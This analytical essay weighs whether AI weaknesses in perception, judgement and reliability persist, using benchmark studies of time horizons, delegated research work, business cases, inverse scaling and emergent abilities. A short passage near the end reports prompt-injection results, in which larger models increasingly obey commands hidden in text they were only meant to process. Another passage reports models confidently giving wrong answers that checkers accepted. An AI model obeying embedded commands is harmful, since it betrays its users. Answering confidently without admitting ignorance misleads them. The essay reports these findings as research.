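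### Successive models on the same visual test

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on recent slopes. It tested 25 models, including several older and newer versions from the same series, on the same 522 questions. Human reviewers chose questions whose answers they agreed on, which avoids much of the bias from selecting questions that particular models fail. People got 93.1% right, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%.

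The questions are about what a picture or video implies. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by Elorian, one of the two companies behind the benchmark, gives examples. One is whether two more books would fit on a library shelf (they would, in the existing gaps). Another is which way the wind is blowing a flag (towards the camera). GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each got both questions wrong on all three attempts, and all three models made the same mistake each time.

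Guo and colleagues excluded questions that could be answered just by looking more closely, so their test doesn't measure perception alone. Even so, when they sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause, 53% came from misjudging something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture didn't show directly, and only 5% came from faulty reasoning.

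Three model series had at least three releases in the test:

| Series | Scores, oldest to newest | Log-odds gain per release | Further releases to reach 93.1% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.8, 5, 5.5) | 23.5%, 30.5%, 44.6% | 0.48 | 6 |
| GPT Sol (5.6, 6, 6.1) | 30.0%, 31.2%, 46.6% | 0.36 | 8 |
| Gemini Flash (3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8) | 32.6%, 31.9%, 39.8%, 41.6% | 0.13 | 23 |

All three series improved by much more than chance would explain. Two of them, like the missing-part scores, barely changed from one release to the next and then rose sharply, so a test of only GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol would have made the skill look flat. A cheaper series did stay flat, with GPT-5.6 Luna scoring 21.6% and GPT-6 Luna 21.0%, but two releases are too few to show whether progress has stopped or only paused.

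The last column is only a rough guide, because releases differ in how much they change, the reasoning settings were not identical, and there are too few scores to show whether the pace will hold. Still, the range from 6 to 23 releases shows how much the pace can vary between developers. The results support the transient view about people, because most of these models were moving towards the human bar. They can't be used to test parity, since the benchmark includes no strong skill for comparison.

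### What more effort at answering can fix

Guo and colleagues also report that the skill improves little with more computation when answering. That holds fairly well for longer reasoning, which raised some scores and lowered others. On questions about what happened before a scene, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 48% to 64% with more reasoning, then fell to 50% at the next setting.

It holds less well when models can use tools. When Claude Opus 5 worked inside Claude Code, a program that let it keep re-examining the material, its score on a subset of 388 questions rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. It used about 15 times as many thinking tokens, but a 20-point gain suggests that the skill does respond to extra computation. With OpenAI's Codex, which took far fewer steps, two models gained 4.9 and 7.5 points. Video scores also depended on how many frames the models saw. GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points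 when the number of frames rose from 10 to 500.

Mistakes about depth, where a model takes two things that overlap in the picture to be next to each other in space, did stay flat. Across four combinations of models and tools, they only fell from 102 to 101. Total failures fell from 944 to 759, mostly because the models caught details they had missed or corrected objects they had misidentified. Enlarging part of a photograph makes small details clearer but doesn't add information about how far away things are.

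Models differ greatly on questions that depend on depth, which counts against depth being a lasting weakness. On questions about whether someone or something could reach a given place, GPT-6 Astra scored between 22% and 26% at all four reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5.5, which has a lower overall score, got between 56% and 63%. The group of questions is small, but a difference that large suggests that the flat line is specific to GPT-6 Astra and not typical of current models.

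## Is judgement improving more slowly than checkable work?

The visual tests all have answer keys, so they are quick to mark, but there is no key for the taste and judgement that Mollick found lacking in Fable 5.2. It can take years to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing, and two good editors may disagree about the same draft. Developers can reward a model automatically for work that a program can check, which is one reason holders of the lasting view expect open-ended work to improve more slowly. This prediction is hard to test because open-ended work is hard to score as well as to reward.

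### Levels and slopes across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) distinguishes how long a task models can manage from how fast that length is growing. METR estimated 50% time horizons from published results on existing benchmarks. Where a benchmark gave only an overall score, METR assumed that longer tasks get harder for models at the same rate as in its own software tasks.

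| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured as time between failures | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful, since longer videos are barely harder | None |

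Computer use had a much shorter time horizon than programming but about the same slope. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a lag of nearly two years, which matches METR's own estimate. If both slopes hold, computer use would eventually reach any given task length, but its horizon would stay 50 times shorter and about two years behind.

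Self-driving had a smaller slope. Its horizon doubles in 20 months, while a skill that doubles every four months improves 32-fold in that time, so the ratio between them grows 16-fold. Driving has little to do with taste or strategy, so slow progress is not unique to judgement.

METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it studied few domains with short horizons, and left open whether those would catch up or stagnate. It also warned that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Benchmarks barely cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Even the computer-use tasks have checkable outcomes, so the study shows that a weak skill can improve quickly, but not whether judgement does.

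The gap between checkable work and judgement may since have widened. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three capability measures, all focused on programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR added some judgement tasks of its own in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The trend continued on METR's main suites. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models like GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

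The 3.6-month figure is fairly solid for these tasks, but it depends on which tasks METR includes. METR's January revision of the task suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The same revision gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. That is faster than 3.6 months, but the difference is not evidence of a slowdown because the suites and periods differ. Errors in the human times seem to matter less. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and most human times in the new suite are also estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's analysis treats human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave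 its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

In one of the new judgement tasks, models design AI evaluations and METR's researchers rate the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so a design can evidently pass the bar without being useful.

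These ratings show that the skill improved, but we can't calculate a slope from them because nobody knows how far apart the labels are. If researchers had scored the designs from 0 to 100, with "clearly below" meaning under 40 and "borderline above" meaning 50 to 60, the year's gain could have been anywhere from 11 to 60 points. The labels also don't show whether models improved steadily or all at once with the latest releases. And if researchers expect more from a design once they have seen better ones, the ratings will understate the progress.

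Models also scored philosophical arguments, but did so less well than people. That comparison doesn't show whether models are improving at the task, or how fast. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

An earlier METR test shows the same unevenness within one model. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 hard software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Mythos 5 was clearly weaker at these choices than at software, but results from one model can't show whether the gap is growing.

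### Research tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate

Companies that use their own agents all day have a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how agents perform on work that its researchers hand over. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

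| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.28 |

These are large gains for seven months, and the longer tasks improved about as much as the shorter ones. The main problem is that OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks, and the mix changed over the period. The invented figures below show how much that could matter by dividing the 2-to-4-hour tasks into those that suit agents well and those that suit them badly.

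| | Share of well-suited tasks | Success on well-suited tasks | Success on badly suited tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 20% | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| October, same agents, better-chosen tasks | 55% | 75% | 10% | 46% |
| October, better agents, harder tasks | 5% | 90% | 44% | 46% |

In the second row, the agents didn't improve, but researchers learned what to delegate. In the third, researchers delegated harder tasks, so the overall figure hides part of the agents' progress. With March's mix of tasks, the better agents would have reached 53%. Both kinds of change are plausible. OpenAI wrote in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, which would make the published gain an underestimate. OpenAI could settle the matter by giving October's agents the tasks from March.

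The average also hides large differences between kinds of delegated work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. Code is the standard example of checkable work, so a simple division between checkable work and judgement doesn't explain these results. Real code has to fit into a large existing system, and a program that passes its tests may still not do what is needed.

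The data doesn't cover most research judgement. OpenAI's September post says that people still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The best evidence on whether this is changing comes from interviews. The Rundown AI reports that staff criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. Like METR's ratings, the interviews indicate that the agents' judgement is improving, but not how fast.

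Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer to open-ended work. It counts Claude as leading a task when the model completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and if Claude has poor judgement about research, it may also misjudge who led the work.

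### Is real work falling behind the benchmarks?

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used such company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that benchmarks badly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He compares horizons at 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Faisal reports that Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks inside the companies at about 9 minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI.

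Naam's benchmark figures are METR horizons estimated from scores on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. For the same models, these estimates are 41 times as long as Google's internal horizon and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. That would put them at roughly six to nine hours. The original forecast in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, is 114 times Google's figure and 111 times OpenAI's. Naam attributes these gaps to a selection effect. Benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work.

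Naam's post also lists three objections from critics, and some simple arithmetic shows how much each could explain.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* may be the wrong measure, but using METR's direct result for GPT-6 Astra instead would leave most of the gap. That result is a working week, or about 40 hours. If this is a 50% horizon, and success falls with task length at the average rate in METR's 2025 study, the 80% horizon is about 8 hours.

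Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not published anything as detailed as they have. Still, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, Anthropic would have to lead OpenAI by about a year and a half to account for it.

The remaining objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is more serious. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that isn't possible on the hardware, or forget to give the agent access to a file. METR removes or repairs tasks with confusing descriptions and faulty scoring, but nobody does that for the tasks in a day's work at OpenAI. If a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them, and its 80% horizon is zero or close to it.

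OpenAI's four published percentages allow a rough check on the size of this effect, and on the slope too. The calculation places each group of tasks at its middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's curve through them:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

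If 15% of October's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 34 minutes instead of 16. With 30% impossible, it would be 77 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

The table also suggests that Naam's claim about slow improvement depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. At 50%, horizons on delegated work doubled about every 5 months, not far behind METR's 3.6. At 80%, they hardly grew. Agents became much more capable of long tasks without becoming comparably more reliable on short ones. But the 80% figures are fragile because they lie far outside the 2 to 8 hours that the data cover. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, October's 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would be under 8 months, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

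Naam finds that the gap is widening, and Faisal estimates that it has roughly tripled since June. METR's trend can explain only part of that increase. Benchmark horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about 2.2-fold in four months, so the gap would have grown only that much even if the horizon on real work had not grown at all. Either the comparison uses a forecast that rises faster than METR's trend, or the measured horizon on real work fell, perhaps because staff delegated harder tasks.

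How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human times are closer to what a new hire or outside contractor would need than to what someone who knows the project would need. An engineer who knows the code might finish in one hour what takes a contractor eight. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, the same agent would have a much shorter horizon by OpenAI's measure than by METR's. This would lower the horizon on real work compared with benchmarks, but it wouldn't reduce the slope unless the advantage of knowing the project grew with task length.

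There is good evidence of a large gap in level, even if 33-fold is too high. The evidence that performance on real work improves far more slowly is weaker, because it comes from a few months of data with a changing mix of tasks and mostly disappears at 50% success.

### Business cases with a marking scheme

Another way to measure judgement is to have experts write down what a good answer should contain. Business schools already do this for their teaching cases, which describe a decision at a real or fictional firm and come with a model solution for instructors. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BusinessCaseBench, a benchmark of 615 questions in 18 disciplines, based on 238 cases. One question asks whether a hospital should promote a division chief whose clinical excellence conflicts with the hospital's collaborative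 culture. Another asks for the valuation of a luxury carmaker and how it would change if a currency fell sharply.

Each question has a checklist based on the instructor's solution, and an AI grader decides which items the answer satisfies. For a subset of questions, three trained annotators wrote their own checklists and graded answers without seeing the automatic ones. Publishers license the cases, which makes it less likely that models saw the solutions during training.

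Patel and colleagues tested four successive OpenAI models released over about two years. The oldest was GPT-4 Turbo and the newest GPT-5.4:

| Scoring | Oldest model | Newest model | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for each item | 63.9% | 87.2% | 23.3 | 1.35 |
| Complete answers only | 13.2% | 47.6% | 34.4 | 1.79 |

Complete answers improved more on both scales, but this needn't reflect a separate skill. The stricter score mostly magnifies the improvement in partial credit. If every checklist had five items, and a model satisfied each one independently at its partial-credit rate, it would have given complete answers to 11% of the questions at the start and 50% at the end, which is close to the actual results.

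The gains are about 0.7 and 0.9 in log-odds a year. Success on METR's software tasks rose faster, by about 1.7 in log-odds a year for a task of fixed length. That figure is based on a time horizon that doubles every 131 days and the average relation between task length and success in the 2025 study. This is the closest we have to a direct comparison of slopes, and it favours the lasting view about parity. But the evidence is weak, because a wide spread of difficulty flattens a test's slope, and business cases from 18 disciplines may well vary more in difficulty than software tasks of a single length.

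BusinessCaseBench may also miss the part of judgement that models are worst at. Patel and colleagues classed 339 questions as subjective and 276 as objective, and found that models did only slightly differently on the two. This may not contradict METR's findings, because a checklist makes a subjective question much more checkable. It gives a model credit for mentioning the considerations that an expert thought important. It is a weaker test of whether the model can find the right question, drop a point that doesn't matter or notice that the whole answer is dull. For example, Mollick's course website was joyless but might have scored well on a checklist because its scholarship was sound.

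Performance varied far more by discipline than by type of question, and the three frontier models that Patel and colleagues compared, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were weakest in the same disciplines. Models improved broadly over two years, not only on quantitative questions, where older models had the most room to gain. A broad improvement could still narrow or widen the gap between the weakest and strongest disciplines, and the direction may depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or log-odds.

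Few of the questions seem to be entirely beyond current methods. Fewer than 7% were too hard for every frontier model, so when one model gave an incomplete answer, another could often give a complete one.

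## When does more compute make a skill worse, and does the decline last?

None of the open-ended skills discussed so far is known to have got worse as models advanced, though some may have improved slowly. A decline would be stronger evidence for the lasting view than slow improvement is. Researchers have found many declines in other skills, but how much these support the lasting view depends on whether they continue in larger models.

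### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest that offered cash prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Entrants submitted results for OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and the organizers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check whether a decline was specific to one series. The models were trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes. None won a higher prize, partly because many didn't show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use. The winning tasks are easy for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

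McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example task | Typical mistake of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the instruction | Memo Trap: complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | "Fonder" |
| The model imitates common human errors | Modus Tollens: if John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? (Yes) | "No" |
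| An easier task resembles the real one | NeQA: which is a beagle not a type of, dog or pigeon? (Pigeon) | "Dog" |
| Correct examples suggest the wrong rule | Hindsight Neglect: David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He won. Was the bet a good decision? (No) | "Yes", because in all ten examples the good bets won and the bad ones lost |

The third explanation also predicts when a decline should end. A small model can't handle the beagle question at all, so it guesses and scores about 50%. A larger one knows that a beagle is a dog but overlooks the "not", so its score drops below 50%, even though on this account it hasn't lost any skill that the small model had. A model that also understands the "not" should do better than both.

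Small models can also score well for reasons unrelated to the skill. Every correct answer in Modus Tollens is "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" would score 100% without doing any logic. Accuracy in most model series fell from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as the models grew.

### What larger models did on the same tasks

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the 11 tasks to Google's PaLM models. The largest used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly five times as many as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still showed inverse scaling on the other four.

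However, a U-shaped curve doesn't have to return to its starting point. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. With only four model sizes, a rise could depend on a single model's result.

McKenzie and colleagues later obtained GPT-4's results on five of the tasks and cited OpenAI's own result on a sixth. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine of the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 and varied how long the models reasoned.

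| Task | PaLM | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | Rose | GPT-4 nearly perfect |
| Hindsight Neglect | U-shaped | GPT-4 at 100% |
| Modus Tollens | U-shaped, largest below smallest | GPT-4 nearly perfect, 2025 models above 98% |
| Into the Unknown (choose the more useful new fact) | Inverse | GPT-4 did well |
| Resisting Correction (repeat a sentence, errors included) | U-shaped, largest below smallest | 2025 models improved with longer reasoning |
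| Redefine (use a new meaning for a familiar symbol) | Inverse | Stable or improved with longer reasoning |
| Pattern Match Suppression (break a repeating pattern) | Inverse | GPT-4 mixed, Claude Sonnet 4 improved with longer reasoning |
| NeQA | U-shaped, largest below smallest | Flat with longer reasoning |
| Memo Trap | U-shaped, largest below smallest | GPT-4 below chance, o3 and o4-mini improved with longer reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 did better without reasoning |
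| Sig Figs (round to significant figures) | U-shaped | Not in either set |
| Prompt Injection (ignore a command hidden in the text) | Inverse | Not in either set |

Improvement with longer reasoning shows that the model has some of the ability, but it doesn't measure how the skill changes with training compute. The organizers also published the tasks, so later models may have seen them during training. Even so, most of the 11 tasks no longer look like lasting weaknesses. Among the retested tasks, the decline lasted longest on Memo Trap, where GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model.

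Better prompts had already weakened the declines in PaLM. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example in the prompt, three of the four remaining declines became U-shaped and the fourth, Redefine, became flat. An example that included its reasoning brought accuracy on Modus Tollens to nearly 100% at every model size, although the example may just have revealed that the answer was yes.

### Declines on ordinary benchmarks

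The contest can't show how common declines are, because its entrants were looking for failures. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for declines in eight standard benchmarks for models that read images. They used 19 open-weight models from four families, and compared smaller and larger models from the same family on narrow categories of question. They counted a decline when the smaller model got at least five more answers right than the larger one, which happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%).

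Most of these declines were dips that didn't continue across the range of sizes. Of the curves that contained a decline, 87% changed direction at least once. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, the smaller one was ahead in just 9 of 666 comparisons. The InternVL3.5 family's scores on engineering questions about the mechanics of materials show how misleading a short range can be:

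| Parameters (billions) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 30 | 38 | 241 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 27.6 | 48.3 | 44.8 | 31.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 27.6 |

Comparing only the last two models suggests a drop of 34 points, but comparing the first and last suggests no change. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 29 questions, where chance typically shifts a score by about 9 points.

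More parameters don't always mean more compute. On a jigsaw task, Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model scored 84% and its 30-billion one scored 60%. The larger model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, in this case 3 billion. If both models trained on the same amount of text, the larger one used less compute. Lower compute can't be the whole explanation, because a 32-billion model that uses all its parameters for each token also scored 22 points below the 4-billion one. Models in a family can also differ in their training data and image-processing components, and any of these differences could have caused a decline.

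Asking the models to reason step by step removed many of the declines. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 of the 375 cases, and the larger model moved ahead in 101. Part of the change came from the smaller models getting worse. Some of it was also expected, because Saxena and colleagues had selected the cases for their large gaps.

### Asking for shorter answers

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) directly tests one possible explanation, that large models over-elaborate and the extra text gives them more chances to go wrong. Hakim ran 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five ordinary text benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion, with an average gap of 28 points.

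Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, first with ordinary prompts and then with an instruction to be brief, such as a limit of 50 words for mathematics. The typical response from a large model shrank from 197 tokens to 78. Large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while small models' accuracy slipped from 84.4% to 81.3%. The effect differed between benchmarks:

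| Benchmark | Problems with a decline | Small models' lead, ordinary prompt | Small models' lead, brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| MMLU-STEM (academic science) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
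| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |

The instruction to write less didn't change the models' parameters or the problems, and it taught them no science or mathematics. If it still let the models solve many more problems, they already had the ability and the ordinary prompt didn't elicit it. The fault was in how people used the models, and both users and developers can fix it. Hakim suggests that training may have caused the habit of writing at length, because human raters tend to prefer longer answers.

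The size of the effect is less certain. Hakim chose the problems because large models had failed them, so almost any change of prompt might have raised their scores somewhat. Testing the same instruction on the other 1,370 problems would show whether brevity helps large models in general or whether losses there offset these gains. Hakim also picked large models that were especially prone to over-elaborating, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. The two reversals involve only 24 problems, and the 7.7-point lead on GSM8K is one problem out of 13. Brevity didn't help at all on BoolQ, so that decline must have another cause.

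### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra inference compute usually helps, but Gema and colleagues built tasks on which it makes performance worse. They tested nine reasoning models: three Claude models, three from OpenAI, two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and DeepSeek R1.

| Task | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Count two items, such as an apple and an orange, despite irrelevant probabilities in the question | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
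| Count two items despite irrelevant Python code | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%. o3 improved when asked to reason for longer |
| Predict a student's grade from study hours, sleep, stress and other habits | Errors grew for several models, which began to rely less on study hours and more on weaker clues |
| Solve logic puzzles with many interlocking clues | Accuracy fell when models chose their own reasoning length. Results were mixed when researchers requested a length |

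Gema and colleagues asked models for more or less reasoning in one experiment. In another, they had each model answer every question five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones. The second method produced more consistent declines, including DeepSeek R1's 40-point fall, but it can't show that length caused the errors. An attempt that goes wrong early may also run longer, because the model keeps generating text to resolve a contradiction. Claude's declines on the counting tasks are better evidence that length causes errors, since they also appeared when the researchers controlled the length.

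The declines depended on distractions that looked relevant. When the distractions were philosophical remarks instead of mathematics, accuracy dropped by at most about 2 points. Accuracy on ordinary school arithmetic did not clearly decline. Giving the models examples of other students' grades largely corrected their grade predictions.

Later work found similar declines elsewhere. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of shorter and longer attempts on four other benchmarks. Longer attempts were better on two and worse on two, but when distracting material was added, they were worse on all four, for every model. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that overthinking began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), a study of more recent reasoning models, distinguishes reasoning that is merely wasteful from reasoning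 that turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

A decline caused by longer reasoning is easier to avoid than one caused by training compute, because the model can still give a shorter answer. A model that does best at 2,000 tokens can stop there, if it or its user can tell when to stop. Training may also help models use the extra length. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes an audio model whose accuracy collapsed as it reasoned for longer. After the researchers rewarded good reasoning steps as well as right answers, its accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

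### More right answers and more wrong ones

A model can also become less reliable while its accuracy rises. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text-editing tasks. They rated each question's difficulty by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. Larger models with more training in following instructions got more questions right overall, but much of the gain was on hard questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. With few exceptions, no model had a range of easy questions on which it could be trusted not to fail.

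Zhou and colleagues also counted how often models avoided answering. To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while a large one gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. Accuracy has more than doubled, but users see 50% more wrong answers. In the study, people checking the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

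Accuracy on easy questions generally improved, but too little, while the models became less willing to admit ignorance. Training choices probably explain much of that change, because developers had penalized answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

Later evidence suggests that failures on easy questions have become rarer but haven't disappeared. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues give dozens of examples of the same problems in models like o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the examples don't show how often these problems occur. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from 15 fairly easy benchmarks. At its highest reasoning setting, o1 made no errors on ten of them and had an average error rate of 0.75%, compared with 1.27% at the medium setting.

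Small changes in wording still lower models' scores. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models that followed an instruction about word count also followed it in slightly different versions of the prompt. Under this stricter standard, GPT-5's score dropped from 96% to 88% and Qwen3-32B's from 83% to 40%. The best models on Humanity's First Exam also lost about ten points when they had to be right consistently. Consistency seems to improve slowly, which is less of a problem for the transient view than a decline would be.

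### Which declines reverse?

The best sign that a decline will reverse is that the same model does well after a small change in how people use it, such as showing it one solved example, setting a word limit or stopping it earlier. These changes can't give the model an ability it lacks, so it must already have the ability, and developers can train it to use that ability without the change.

Whether a decline lasts also depends on its cause. McKenzie and colleagues expected larger models to eventually stop confusing an easy task with the real one and copying accidental patterns in examples. That has mostly happened. They were less sure about memorized text and imitated human errors, because pretraining rewards a model for reproducing both. Scores have since recovered on Modus Tollens, which tests for imitated human errors. They recovered more slowly and less completely on Memo Trap, which tests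 whether a model recites memorized text when told not to.

They expected prompt injection to be the most likely exception. In that task, models improved up to about 10²¹ operations, as they learned to repeat or capitalize a sentence. Beyond that point they got worse, because they became better at following instructions and increasingly obeyed commands inside the sentence that they were supposed to ignore. A more capable model can be easier to mislead if training doesn't teach it to tell its user's text from material it is only meant to work on. McKenzie and colleagues suggest marking the different parts of the input during training, which may fix this decline where scale alone might not.

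*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) found a similar decline three years later. Without reasoning, larger models in the Qwen3 family were worse at ignoring stray instructions in reference text. Reasoning made models of up to about 32 billion parameters even worse at this, but it helped the larger ones. That could be the start of a U-shaped recovery, but the larger models are also mixtures of experts, so the improvement may not be due to their size.

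## When does a flat skill suddenly improve, and can the jump be foreseen?

A skill that stays flat as compute grows may have reached its limit, or it may be about to jump. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which a skill improved abruptly after a long flat stretch. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extending the smaller models' curve would not have predicted it.

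| Skill | Model series | Training compute at which scores first clearly beat chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (academic exam) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (resisting common misconceptions) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

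These thresholds are specific to each series of models. Google's LaMDA needed about four times as much compute as GPT-3 to do similar arithmetic. Some of the suddenness comes from gaps in training compute between the models tested. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations scored at chance, and those trained with 3 × 10²³ or more scored clearly above chance. Later studies with more models found that the rise starts at roughly 3 to 5 × 10²² operations.

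On Word in Context, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected its architecture or training objective and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change, after a roughly tenfold increase in compute within its own series. A convincing architectural explanation for a flat skill can therefore be wrong, so similar explanations for visual perception should be treated with caution.

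### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get every one right. If each step succeeds with chance p, the whole task succeeds with chance p¹⁰. That is 3% when p is 0.7 and 60% when p is 0.95. In the invented example below, the log-odds of a single step rise by the same amount, about 1.05, with every tenfold increase in compute:

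| Tenfold increases in compute | Success on one step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 70% | 3% |
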